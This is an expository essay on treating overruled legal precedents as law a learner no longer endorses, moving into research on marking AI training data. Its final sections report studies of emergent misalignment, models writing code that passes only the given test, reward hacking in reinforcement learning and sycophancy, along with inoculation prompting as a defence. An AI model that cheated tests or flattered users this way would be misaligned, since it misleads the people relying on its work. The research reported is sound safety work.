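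A court may keep a precedent it thinks is wrong because people have relied on it and overruling it would be too disruptive, so keeping a precedent doesn't necessarily mean endorsing its reasoning. The factors also tend to favor the same outcome. The majorities in *Janus*, *Ramos* and *Slaughter* each found that every factor they considered favored overruling, and Sotomayor found that every one of them favored keeping *Humphrey's*. If the factors were independent tests, we would expect more mixed results. They may be better evidence of how judges justify a decision to overrule than of what led them to it.

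### Disowning a method but keeping its results

Sometimes the Court rejects a way of reasoning without reopening earlier cases that relied on it. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

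For forty years, courts had used the old method to uphold particular agency actions. Roberts wrote that those holdings remained good law, including the one in *Chevron*, which had let the Environmental Protection Agency treat a whole factory as a single source of pollution. A court's reliance on *Chevron* would not be enough reason to overrule its decision. Kagan doubted in dissent that this would stop a judge who wanted to revisit an old case, since the judge could usually find another reason.

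So a learner should treat an overruled decision's reasoning and its result separately. After 2024, *Chevron* is bad evidence of how a judge should read a statute but still good evidence of what counts as a source of pollution. The surviving results show which rules the courts will enforce, but a court deciding the same cases without *Chevron* might not reach them.

### Repudiation outside an ordinary overruling

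The Court can also condemn a precedent in a case that doesn't depend on it. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), it upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for defying a wartime order that excluded people of Japanese ancestry from parts of the West Coast. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld limits on entry to the United States by people from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. In dissent, Sotomayor compared the two decisions. Roberts replied that *Korematsu* had nothing to do with the case, but was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and had no place in constitutional law.

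His remark was a dictum on the usual definition, because the Court would have upheld the entry limits without it. A strict lawyer could therefore maintain that *Korematsu* has not been overruled, but the Court no longer seems to endorse it. No justice defended *Korematsu* in 2018, whereas four justices defended *Abood*, which the Court overruled that same week. The dictum is stronger evidence of what the Court stands by than many formal overrulings are.

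It is less clear what Roberts was rejecting. Sotomayor welcomed the repudiation of *Korematsu* but argued that the majority had repeated its worst part, a readiness to accept the government's national security claims without examining them closely. Roberts thought that excluding citizens from their homes because of their race was entirely different from regulating the entry of foreigners. The justices agreed that *Korematsu* was wrong but disagreed about which later decisions shared its mistake.

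### Dworkin on judicial mistakes

In his essay "Hard Cases" (1975), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, who has superhuman skill and patience and looks for the principles that best justify all the past decisions of his legal system. Different people made those decisions at different times for different reasons, so no consistent set of principles will justify them all, and Hercules must classify some as mistakes.

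Dworkin separated two kinds of authority in a past decision. Its specific authority is its power to bring about the legal consequences it lays down. Its gravitational force is its influence on cases those terms don't cover. Dworkin based this influence on fairness, because a court that gave one person a remedy should treat others alike unless it can state a principle that distinguishes them. When Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, classifies a decision as a mistake, he denies its gravitational force, so he may not use it to argue for a similar result elsewhere. The decision may still keep its specific authority, in which case Dworkin called the mistake embedded. If it loses that authority too, he called the mistake corrigible.

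Between 2020 and 2026, *Humphrey's* was close to being an embedded mistake. It still protected the FTC's commissioners, but the Court refused to use it to justify protecting anyone else. *Slaughter* then took away its specific authority too. The agency actions that survived *Loper Bright* are another example of embedded mistakes. They remain lawful, but the method that justified them can't justify new ones.

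Overruling a precedent does not necessarily undo the convictions that relied on it. A year after *Ramos*, the Court held in *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021) that prisoners who had already exhausted their ordinary appeals could not use the new unanimous-jury rule to challenge their convictions in federal court. Some people therefore stayed in prison on ten-to-two verdicts that would now be invalid. By contrast, Fred Korematsu's conviction was undone before the precedent was rejected. A federal trial court set it aside in 1983, after researchers found that the government had misled the Supreme Court about the military danger. The trial court had no power to overrule the 1944 decision in *Korematsu*, and 35 years passed before Roberts denied that the decision had any legal force.

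Hercules needs a general account of which decisions are mistakes, so he can't call one a mistake simply because it is inconvenient. He also has to show that his theory of the law is stronger with those exceptions than without them. Dworkin suggested two kinds of argument for treating a decision as a mistake. Hercules may show that its principle has lost its appeal among lawyers and is unlikely to produce further decisions of the same kind, or he may argue that the principle is unjust. A learner could look for the loss of appeal in later cases, but it would need moral premises to find the injustice, for the same reason Kim and colleagues gave about conduct.

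The theory also leaves room for disagreement. Roberts and Sotomayor both looked for the principle that best explained a century of cases about presidential firings, and each treated the other's main precedent as the mistake. Dworkin thought such questions have right answers even when nobody can prove them, but someone who accepts this still has to decide which judge, if either, came closer.

### New judges or discovered errors?

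When the U.S. Supreme Court overrules a decision, it usually calls the decision an error. According to the official summary of *Janus* (2018), *Abood* (1977) "erred". A skeptic would reply that the Court got new members who disagreed with the old ones, and that nobody had discovered anything between the two cases.

*Janus* fits this account well. The news story *Supreme Court Ruling Delivers a Sharp Blow to Labor Unions* recalls that an earlier challenge to union fees ended in a four-to-four tie because Justice Scalia had died soon after the argument. His successor, Gorsuch, joined the five-justice majority in *Janus*. The legal question was the same, and the result depended on who filled one seat. Dinner (2018), a legal historian, points out that the Court had been unanimous in *Abood*. A poll of every justice who had judged the question would have favored *Abood*. Kagan wrote that the majority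 overruled it because they had never liked it. The *Dobbs* dissenters likewise wrote that the Court had reversed course only because its composition had changed.

The skeptic can also point to *Colorado II*. In 2001, four justices wanted to strike down the spending limits, and Justice Thomas wrote the dissent. He is the only member of that Court still serving, so nobody who upheld the limits in 2001 changed their mind in 2026. Kavanaugh wrote in his opinion that later precedents had "amply vindicated" Thomas's dissent. But the Court was divided in those cases too, and the votes came from justices who already shared Thomas's view of campaign spending.

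In Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term*, the former judge Nancy Gertner argues that overruling sped up once Trump had secured a majority of six conservative justices. According to Pew, 1.4% of rulings overturned a precedent in the 2005–2024 terms, down from 2.0% in the previous twenty terms and 2.1% in the twenty before those. These figures don't appear to support her claim, but they don't refute it either, because a rise after 2018 might not show up in an average that starts in 2005, and the figures include neither *Slaughter* nor the overruling of *Colorado II*.

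A change of judges is poor evidence for the skeptic's view that there was no error, though, because we would expect to see it either way. Overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and justices serve for around two decades, so most of the original judges will usually have left by then, whether the overruling was wise or foolish. This was true even of *Gideon*, which few people now regard as a mistake. None of the six justices in the 1942 *Betts* majority was still on the Court when *Gideon* overruled it in 1963.

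An overruling is more informative when a judge abandons his own earlier view. In *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976), Justice Blackmun joined a majority of five who held that Congress could not impose its minimum-wage law on the states' "traditional governmental functions". Nine years later, in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), he wrote for a majority of five who overruled that decision. Justice O'Connor had replaced Justice Stewart, a member of the 1976 majority, but she took the same side as he had, so Blackmun's change of vote decided the case. He explained that courts had tried and failed to work out which functions were traditional. This looks like learning from experience, but Justice Rehnquist predicted in dissent that his side would one day regain the majority.

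Agreement among judges who usually disagree is also good evidence. The votes in *Ramos* crossed the usual lines. SCOTUSblog's *Ramos v. Louisiana* shows that Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor sided with Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Thomas, while Kagan joined most of Alito's dissent. It also reports that Sotomayor thought overruling *Apodaca* was "compelled" because the decision conflicted with two separate lines of precedent and because the Louisiana and Oregon laws had racist origins. The dissenters argued about stare decisis and didn't claim that *Apodaca* was right. New appointments to the Court can't easily explain that much agreement.

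How a learner should treat the old decision depends on which explanation is right. If the Court discovered an error, a learner should discount the precedent from the day the Court issued it, along with later decisions that rest on it. After *Ramos*, for example, decades of non-unanimous convictions are no longer evidence of what a fair trial requires. If circumstances changed, the old decision may have been right when the Court made it, and a learner could still use it for circumstances like the original ones. Kavanaugh's argument about the declining power of parties would be a reason to stop applying *Colorado II* in 2026 without marking it as wrong in 2001, though he also thought it was wrong then.

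Even if the Court overruled a precedent only because its judges changed, the official-acts account still lets a learner say what the Court endorses now. An institution can change its position by changing its members, as a legislature does after an election. But the learner should treat the new rule as the Court's position from a certain date, not as a correction of what it endorsed before. It should also expect that the rule could change again, especially after a close vote with a strong dissent. The learner can't infer from the new rule what the people affected could all accept, since unions and objecting workers remained as far apart after *Janus* as before.

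Even when a court overrules a precedent because it was wrong, the error may be legal rather than moral. The *Dobbs* majority held that the Constitution leaves abortion to elected legislatures, and Alito explicitly took no view on whether abortion is immoral. A learner that read the overruling of *Roe* as disapproval of abortion would learn a norm the Court never stated. *Slaughter* likewise settles that a president may fire the FTC's commissioners at will, but not whether independent regulators are a good idea. Three of the nine justices still think the Court got the law right in 1935.

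## Learning law from cases that include overruled ones

A learner has to notice that a case has been overruled before it can decide what the overruling means. Suppose 41 people have moved abroad and asked a court in their home country to let them pay income tax in the new country instead. Each had a permanent job there but had stayed only a month. In the first 40 cases, the court refused because the stay was too short. In the 41st, the home country's highest court overruled the leading case and held that a permanent job was enough. A 42nd person in the same situation now applies.

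A learner that predicts outcomes in proportion to their past frequency will put the applicant's chance of losing at 40 in 41. A learner that always predicts the more common outcome will keep predicting a loss until applicants have won 40 more cases. A learner that tracks which decisions are still law will predict that she wins, as any competent tax lawyer would.

Giving more weight to recent cases doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each decision counts for a fixed fraction g of the one after it. The 40 old decisions then have a total weight of g + g² + … + g⁴⁰, against a weight of 1 for the new one, so the new one prevails only if g is about one half or less. But then the latest decision always outweighs all the earlier ones combined, and a single mistake by a trial judge would make the learner abandon 40 sound precedents. The facts and outcomes look the same whether the new decision is an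 overruling or a mistake, so the learner has to know which court decided the case and what it wrote.

Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, report that fewer than 1% of cases overrule another, and that those that do usually do so in only one sentence. A language model trained to predict the text of court opinions could therefore predict all of these sentences badly and lose little accuracy overall.

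### What citators flag

Lawyers have the same problem, and they solve it with citators, reference services that list the later cases citing a decision and flag those that cast doubt on it. The two main American citators are Shepard's, owned by LexisNexis, and KeyCite, part of Westlaw. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) describes how they work. Both put a colored symbol on the case and attach a short phrase to each later case that treats it negatively. Shepard's uses a fixed list of defined phrases, each tied to a symbol. For example, "overruled in part by" gets a red hexagon, and "criticized by" gets a yellow triangle. KeyCite has only red and yellow flags, and takes its phrases from the opinions without defining them.

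A developer could use these flags as training labels, but a flag covers a whole case, and courts often reject only part of one. In Shepard's, "overruled in part" means that the same court has expressly nullified one or more parts of the decision, but the phrase doesn't identify which. A Vanderbilt University library guide warns that the criticized issue may not be the one a researcher cares about, so the researcher has to read the later case. A learner that discarded every case with a red symbol would lose a lot of good law, such as *Chevron*'s holding about factory pollution, which survived when the case's method was overruled.

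Courts also abandon precedents without saying so. The Constitution Annotated list from 2014 marks the Supreme Court's express overrulings with an asterisk. *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended segregation in public schools, has an asterisk for overruling two earlier school cases, but the list attributes the overruling of *Plessy* to *Gayle v. Browder* (1956) instead, without an asterisk. Other entries have notes such as "in effect" or "limited". Going by this list, a learner that waited for an express statement would have kept treating segregated railway cars as lawful.

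Citators also make mistakes. In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared Shepard's, KeyCite and a third service, Bloomberg's BCite, on 357 pairs of cases in which at least one service had labeled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs, according to a review of the study in Jotwell. Hellyer read the opinions himself and found that Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite over two thirds. The Supreme Court had overruled four of the earlier cases. Every service labeled at least one of these overrulings as something else, and one service got three of the four wrong. Hellyer also traced how a mistake about one case led to mistakes about others.

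Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate for overrulings. The sample also leaves out citations that all three services agreed were harmless, so the services would disagree much less often over an ordinary list of citations. But it also can't include negative treatment that all three missed.

Kirschenfeld's figures show that the services do better when the damage is plain. He started with 3,800 cases that a simple program, Fastcase's Bad Law Bot, had marked as negative because later opinions cited them with standard phrases such as "overruled by". KeyCite had red-flagged 3,465 (91%) of them. He then looked at 116 of the cases with yellow flags. Shepard's and KeyCite agreed on the most damaging later case for only 31 of these. For one of the 31, a 1994 decision, KeyCite reported that the later court had "declined to follow" it, while Shepard's reported that the court had "criticized"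 it. Bad Law Bot found a different opinion, in which the court noted that the 1994 decision had been overruled on other grounds.

The absence of a flag can also mislead. LexisNexis, which has an interest in the result, compared the two services on 1,000 cases and found that KeyCite left 77.3% without a flag, while Shepard's put a signal on 98.7%. Shepard's also marks positive treatment, so its higher figure doesn't show that it is more accurate. But a learner that relied on KeyCite's flags alone couldn't tell a case that courts have followed for decades from one that nobody has cited.

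### Finding overrulings in the text

A learner could instead read the opinions, starting by recognizing sentences that overrule a case. To test this step, Zheng and colleagues used 2,400 sentences from Casetext, a legal research company. Its attorneys had picked out the overruling sentences, and the others came at random from its archive. The researchers scored each model by F1, which combines the share of overruling sentences it finds with the share of sentences it flags that are in fact overruling. A perfect score is 1. A simple neural network scored 0.91, the small language model BERT 0.96, and a version of BERT trained on court decisions 0.97. Zheng and colleagues consider the task easy because judges tend to use explicit words like "overrule" and "disapprove".

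Detecting overruling sentences would be harder in a real archive. The random sentences are easy to reject (one concerns a syringe hidden in a purse), and few will resemble "we decline to overrule" or "the judge overruled the objection". Overruling sentences are also rare in a real archive. If 1% of opinions contain one each and an opinion has 200 sentences, only one sentence in 20,000 overrules anything. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 200 false alarms for every real overruling.

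The sentence that overrules a case may not name it. In one of the Casetext examples, a court approves the view of one district court of appeal and disapproves "the decisions of the fourth district", and a reader has to find those decisions elsewhere in the opinion. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five language models on this harder task, using 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases. They gave the models the full text of each overruling decision, half of which ran to more than 17,600 words. They then asked which case or cases the decision had overruled, whether it had overruled the earlier case, which they named, and whether the earlier case had overruled the later one.

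| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.9% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that the models can apply a simple rule about dates but don't understand the opinions. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the right answer was always yes to the second question and always no to the third. A model that always answered no would score 0% on the second and 100% on the third, which is close to Qwen3's result. These two questions also can't show how often a model would confirm an overruling that never happened, since in every pair the later case overruled the earlier one rather than just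 discussing it.

In the first two columns, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right cases for 173 decisions but confirmed the overruling for only 100, so for at least 73 decisions it identified the overruling when asked one question but failed to confirm it when asked the other. Most of its failures to confirm were "unknown" answers (131). GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 3 times, but 55 times it denied an overruling announced in the opinion it was given. Denials are worse for a learner, because it could look up a case it had marked "unknown" but would keep applying one it had wrongly classed as good law.

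Some wrong answers were partly right. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, and a model that named only one got no credit. In other wrong answers, models confused the overruled case with another that the opinion mentions. For *Garland v. Washington* (1914), however, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave *Miles v. Graham*, a 1925 case that the opinion could not have cited. The Constitution Annotated list includes *Miles* as a case the Court overruled in 1939, so the model may have recalled an overruled case from its training instead of finding one in the text.

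Older overrulings were harder to identify, especially for GPT-5. It named the right cases for 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of the earlier ones, though there were only 17 of these. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to old legal language and citation styles, and to training data that is mostly recent law.

All five models date from mid-2025 and newer ones are much stronger, but nobody seems to have published a rerun. The nearest recent work is *CaseFacts* (2026), a test of whether models can check legal claims against the cases. To find claims that a later case had overruled, *CaseFacts* looked for contradictions between cases. It first tried a standard contradiction detector, a small model based on BERT, but the output was too poor to use. It then gave a prompted model the dates of both rulings to establish which came first, and reserved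 the "overruled" label for clear instances. Since the failed model was small and old, this shows little about current systems, but it does suggest that skill at spotting contradictory sentences doesn't carry over easily to overrulings.

A learner also has more than one chance to notice an overruling, because later opinions that cite the case repeat that it was overruled. Bad Law Bot relied on this repetition. If the learner missed the overruling in a quarter of opinions, and its errors were independent, it would miss it in three opinions in a row less than 2% of the time. The errors would not be fully independent, though, and there may not yet be three later opinions that mention a recent overruling.

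### Horty's reason model

A learner that knows a court has overruled a case must still work out how this affects other cases. The philosopher John Horty's reason model, which researchers in AI and law use to study precedent, gives a precise way to do this. The definitions and the tax example used here come from *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022).

The model represents a case by its facts X, its outcome, and the reason R that the court gave. The facts are a set of factors, each of which favors one side. A month's stay favors the home country, and a permanent job abroad favors the applicant. R contains some or all of the factors that favor the winner. Now take any set U of factors that favor the loser and any set V that favor the winner. Then

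the case ranks V above U if U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V

The loser's factors were all present, and V includes at least the reason the court found sufficient to outweigh them. Each of the 40 old decisions therefore ranks a short stay above a permanent job.

In a consistent set of cases, a later court may reach any decision that doesn't reverse an existing ranking. It can therefore distinguish earlier cases, whereas overruling them would reverse a ranking. Suppose an applicant has a month's stay and a permanent job, but has also opened a bank account and registered a car. The court can't rule for her because of the job alone, since the old cases rank that below a short stay. But it can rule for her because of the job, the account and the car together, since no earlier applicant had all three and so no case has ranked them.

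### What happens when two cases conflict

Canavotto's example has two precedents. Mr. A had a permanent job abroad but had stayed only a month, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs. B also had a job and a month's stay, plus a bank account, and she won because of the job. His case therefore ranks the short stay above the job, while hers ranks them in the opposite order.

If later decisions had to leave the set of past cases consistent, none would be allowed, because the set is already inconsistent. Horty therefore suggested a weaker requirement, that a decision must not add any new conflict. Canavotto proves that, whatever conflicts the set contains, a court always has at least one permitted decision and never has to decide for both sides. The check is also practical. Canavotto shows that the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of cases and is at most 82 for 41 cases,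 whereas comparing every possible pair of opposing sets of factors would take about a billion comparisons with 30 factors.

The next person, Mr. C, has a job abroad and a month's stay, but still owns a house at home. He must lose, because only the job is in his favor, and under Mr. A's case, a job counts for less than a short stay. Mrs. B won, but she had no house at home, so her case doesn't show that a job outweighs a short stay and a house together.

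Canavotto doesn't suppose that either decision overruled the other. If Mrs. B's did, we can delete Mr. A's and apply the same definitions again.

| New applicant | Both decisions kept | Mr. A's decision deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A month's stay and a permanent job | Court may decide either way | Applicant must win |
| The same, with a house at home (Mr. C) | Applicant must lose | Court may decide either way |

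Keeping the overruled case in the set does damage even under a rule designed to tolerate conflict. It lets a court repeat the result that the higher court rejected, and it compels a court to rule against Mr. C. If the case is deleted, a court can still rule against him, but it must rely at least partly on the house.

Where both outcomes are permitted, Canavotto suggests comparing how many precedents each possible decision contradicts and how many support it. This is sensible when the law has left a conflict unresolved. But if a learner applied it to the 41 tax cases without first removing the overruled ones, a ruling for the new applicant would contradict 40 cases and have the support of one, and the count would favor the old rule again. (The 40 would have to differ in some minor facts, because the model treats identical cases as one.)

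Removing only the case that the court named would not be enough either. In an overruling opinion, the court often names the leading case but not the 39 that followed it, and a citator may have flagged only the leading case as overruled. Each of the 39 imposes the same ranking, so the left-hand column of the table still applies if even one of them remains.

### Working out which cases no longer bind

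Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, propose a way to identify the cases that don't bind later courts. They extend a formal model of precedent with dates and a hierarchy of courts, including which courts' decisions bind which others. This lets them define two kinds of non-binding case, those that were overruled and those decided *per incuriam*, where the court overlooked an authority it had to follow. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) develops the idea into a logic for identifying both kinds and removing them from the binding precedents.

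If the highest court decided Mrs. B's case, the decision displaces Mr. A's and the 39 others like it, whether or not the court named them. If a trial court decided her case while Mr. A's was binding, hers should be removed instead. The method can therefore distinguish an overruling from a recent mistake, which no weighting by date could do. There is also a reason to keep old decisions that rested on both a short stay and a house at home, since Mrs. B's case doesn't conflict with them.

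The results depend on which factors a person chooses to list. *Humphrey's* distinguished *Myers* on the basis of "quasi-judicial" work. If the list omitted that factor, the two decisions would seem to contradict each other, and a program would record that the Court had overruled *Myers* in 1935.

Lower courts may not treat a Supreme Court precedent as overruled before the Supreme Court does. A program that inferred overrulings from conflicts between decisions might therefore have discarded *Colorado II* too soon and wrongly predicted that the Sixth Circuit would strike down the spending limits in 2024. But a program that waited for an express statement that a case was overruled would have kept *Plessy*. A learner may need to track separately which precedents lower courts must still apply and what the Supreme Court would probably decide if asked.

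It also matters whether the learner has the court's reasons or only the facts and outcomes. With only facts and outcomes, it can use Horty's result model, which *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats as a special case of the reason model, where the reason consists of every factor that favored the winner. Mrs. B's case would then show only that a job and a bank account together outweigh a short stay, so an applicant with a job but no account could still lose, even though the court had held that the job was enough. This reading underestimates how much the overruling changed, but it protects the learner when a court's opinion is too broad, as many lawyers thought Taft's was in *Myers*.

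A learner should keep overruled cases on record after removing them from the binding precedents, because some questions depend on the earlier law. A tax inspector reviewing an old return may need to know what the rule was that year. The prisoners who could not benefit from *Ramos* are still serving sentences that only the earlier law explains. If the learner stores the dates when each ranking was in force, it can answer questions about both past and present law.

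## Marking training data as endorsed or merely observed

A database can store the date on which an overruled case stopped being law, but a language model has no separate place for such facts. Developers first train it to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training minimizes the total loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of the text.

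Suppose 20% of the replies in an online forum are insults. A model that fits the forum perfectly will produce insults in 20% of its replies, even if nearly all the members dislike them. The model has learned the descriptive norm (what members do), but its training did not require it to learn the injunctive norm (what members approve of).

One remedy is to mark the training text, much as a citator flags cases. The model still learns from all the replies, but it can learn that some are examples to follow and others are only things people wrote.

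### Good and bad tokens

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added two tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for good text and one for bad. They put one of these tokens before every sentence or line of code in the training data, and later started the model's writing with the good token. This is called conditional training, because the model learns how probable each text is given its mark. In the forum example, a model trained on a perfectly marked archive would learn to write no insults after the good token and only insults after the bad one.

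Automatic scorers chose the tokens. For offensive language, a classifier estimated how likely a sentence was to be toxic. For private information, a program counted items such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. For Python code, a tool counted violations of the language's style guide.

The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. After ordinary training, the average toxicity score of a model's writing was 0.0141, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. After conditional training it was 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The same classifier assigned the marks and graded the results, so the model may have learned partly to avoid whatever the classifier detects. Still, the models trained on marked data also did better when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, though their scores worsened with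 each of the ten rounds.

Marking the data from the start of training worked better than marking it late. On private information, the model that saw marks throughout training scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for one that saw them only in the second half (lower is better). Korbak and colleagues conclude that teaching a model good behavior from the outset is more effective than letting it learn bad behavior and then trying to undo it.

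### Tags that a model learns to trust

The researchers fixed the roles of the good and bad tokens by always starting the model's output with the good one. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) asked whether a model can learn on its own which marks indicate reliable text.

They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases, such as one stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about them, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Each definition began with one of two tags, both meaningless strings of six letters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second tag never did.

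In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on new definitions, with no questions that could show which were true. They then tested it on questions about the new aliases. It answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, so it had learned more from those definitions, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for doing so.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as "small but significant". It appeared in models with a billion parameters or more and grew with model size. It also depended on details that shouldn't matter to a reader, such as whether the famous name came last in the definition. In one test, a third tag that was new to the model did better than the reliable one, and they couldn't explain why.

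The tags indicated factual reliability, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn which sources to trust on moral questions in the same way. It does suggest that models may pick up unintended marks. The style of an encyclopedia or an anonymous message board could serve as a tag if text in that style is accurate or inaccurate often enough.

### The same code with a different request

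Sometimes the reason for an act is the most informative mark. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by expressing anti-human views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley's group also ran a control in which the requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models in this control did not become broadly misaligned.

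The difference makes sense if the model learns from the whole exchange. Someone who gives out dangerous code without warning is probably careless or malicious, while someone who supplies it for a security class is being helpful. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with the teaching requests still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, but did not acquire the bad character that would usually explain it.

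### How inoculation prompting works

Tan and colleagues see the teaching request as one case of a general technique called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same idea and published it in the same month, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

The developer starts with examples that teach something useful along with something unwanted, and writes an instruction that asks for the unwanted part. The developer adds this instruction to each example's prompt without changing the answers, then trains the model on the examples in the usual way. When people use the trained model, the developer leaves the instruction out.

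Wichers and colleagues applied this to programs that pass the one test provided without solving the problem. The table shows an invented example of the same kind.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Write a function that returns the largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 2 it should return 9. | The same request, with an added instruction that the code should pass this test and fail on any other list |
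| Answer in the training data | A function that returns 9 for every list | A function that returns 9 for every list |
| What the answer exemplifies | Cheating | Doing as asked |

Researchers trained a model on data in which every solution cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems correctly after training than before. Presumably the same examples that might have taught it to cheat also taught it to write working Python and follow a request.

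Tan and colleagues show most clearly how the technique can separate two lessons in the same data. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on answers to math problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later wrote capitalized English, which appeared in none of the training answers, in 35% of its answers under one ordinary prompt and 75% under another. When they included an instruction to use capitals, it wrote Spanish with normal capitalization in at least 96% of its answers. When the training prompts included neither instruction, it produced each of these combinations at most 3% of the time.

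The technique also worked against emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code, cheating at tests, or odd tastes in art made models broadly misaligned, but including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training largely prevented this. The art result is surprising because liking out-of-tune recorder solos harms nobody. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treated these answers as signs of ill will. If they are right, a model that learns norms from records may treat unpopular tastes as moral faults unless the data offers another explanation.

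Small changes in wording can matter a lot. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which it praised users for correct answers to math problems, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

### Does the instruction explain the behavior away?

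Both groups think the technique works because the instruction already accounts for the behavior. A model that has been told to cheat expects a cheating answer, so when it sees one it has little left to learn. Wichers and colleagues put this into a rough formula:

change in the behavior without the instruction = k × (rate in the training answers − rate the instruction produces before training)

Here k is the share of what the model learns under the instruction that carries over to ordinary use. Suppose every training answer cheats and k is 1, so all of it carries over. If the instruction already makes the model cheat 90% of the time before training, the model has 10 percentage points left to learn. If the instruction makes it cheat only 40% of the time, it has 60 points left. In a test with different writing styles, the measured values of k were mostly close to 1.

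The formula also predicts that if an instruction brings out a good trait along with the bad one, training will teach less of both. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful stopped it from learning playfulness. The instruction also stopped it from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be warm. When the answers were brief and playful, an instruction to be brief did not stop the model from learning playfulness.

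Several results fit this explanation. In four settings, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about writing code gave no protection when it didn't mention flaws, even though its wording was similar to that of an effective prompt. They also taught a model that a character named Alice speaks German, and "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against German. The same prompt didn't work on a model that hadn't been taught about Alice.

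Other results fit the formula less well. The model that learned to solve more problems from cheating examples had not cheated under any of the instructions before training, so the formula predicts that the instructions should have had no effect. The model had no earlier training in following instructions, however, and may have learned to follow them during this training. In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, a model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers written by a model that already preferred them. An instruction to hate owls prevented this just as effectively as an instruction to love them, though it can hardly have made a preference for owls less surprising.

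*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation directly by measuring the loss, using answers written in an "evil" persona and the same Qwen model.

| Added to the training prompts | Average loss per token before training | Evil score after training (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 | 91.7 |
| Instructions to be evil | 3.358 | 31.6 |
| Neutral instructions | 3.831 | About 87 |

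The evil instructions lowered the loss by 0.345, making the actual words about 1.4 times as probable on average. Neutral instructions didn't lower the loss and barely protected the model, as the explanation predicts.

But Grant and colleagues don't think this is the full explanation. Instructions to be sycophantic, which have little to do with evil, left scores anywhere from 12 to 84. Much of the remaining evil also disappeared when the researchers tested the model under a different system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) from the one used in training, which suggests that the model had partly tied the behavior to the setting where it learned it. A related method, which adds a pattern of internal activity associated with evil instead of an instruction, protected the model about as well but raised the loss. Protection therefore doesn't always require making the data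 less surprising, though the two methods may work differently.

Training under the evil instructions also kept the model from fully learning a harmless habit that the instructions never mentioned. When all the evil answers were in capital letters, a model trained without the instructions learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 54.8% for a model trained with them.

An inoculated example shows a model cheating because someone asked it to. Training on it leaves the model's existing standards more or less intact, but doesn't teach the model that cheating is wrong. When Grant and colleagues further trained a model that was already thoroughly evil on evil answers, adding the instructions changed its score by only 0.7 points. So the technique can help a developer who has a decent model and messy data, but it can't give a model standards it lacks.

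Africa and Holmes (2026), citing Anthropic's risk reports in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, write that the company used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. This shows that a leading developer finds the technique useful, but not how much it affected either model's behavior. Africa and Holmes also cite a study in which the technique only partly protected against cheating during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

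### Marks made from new tokens

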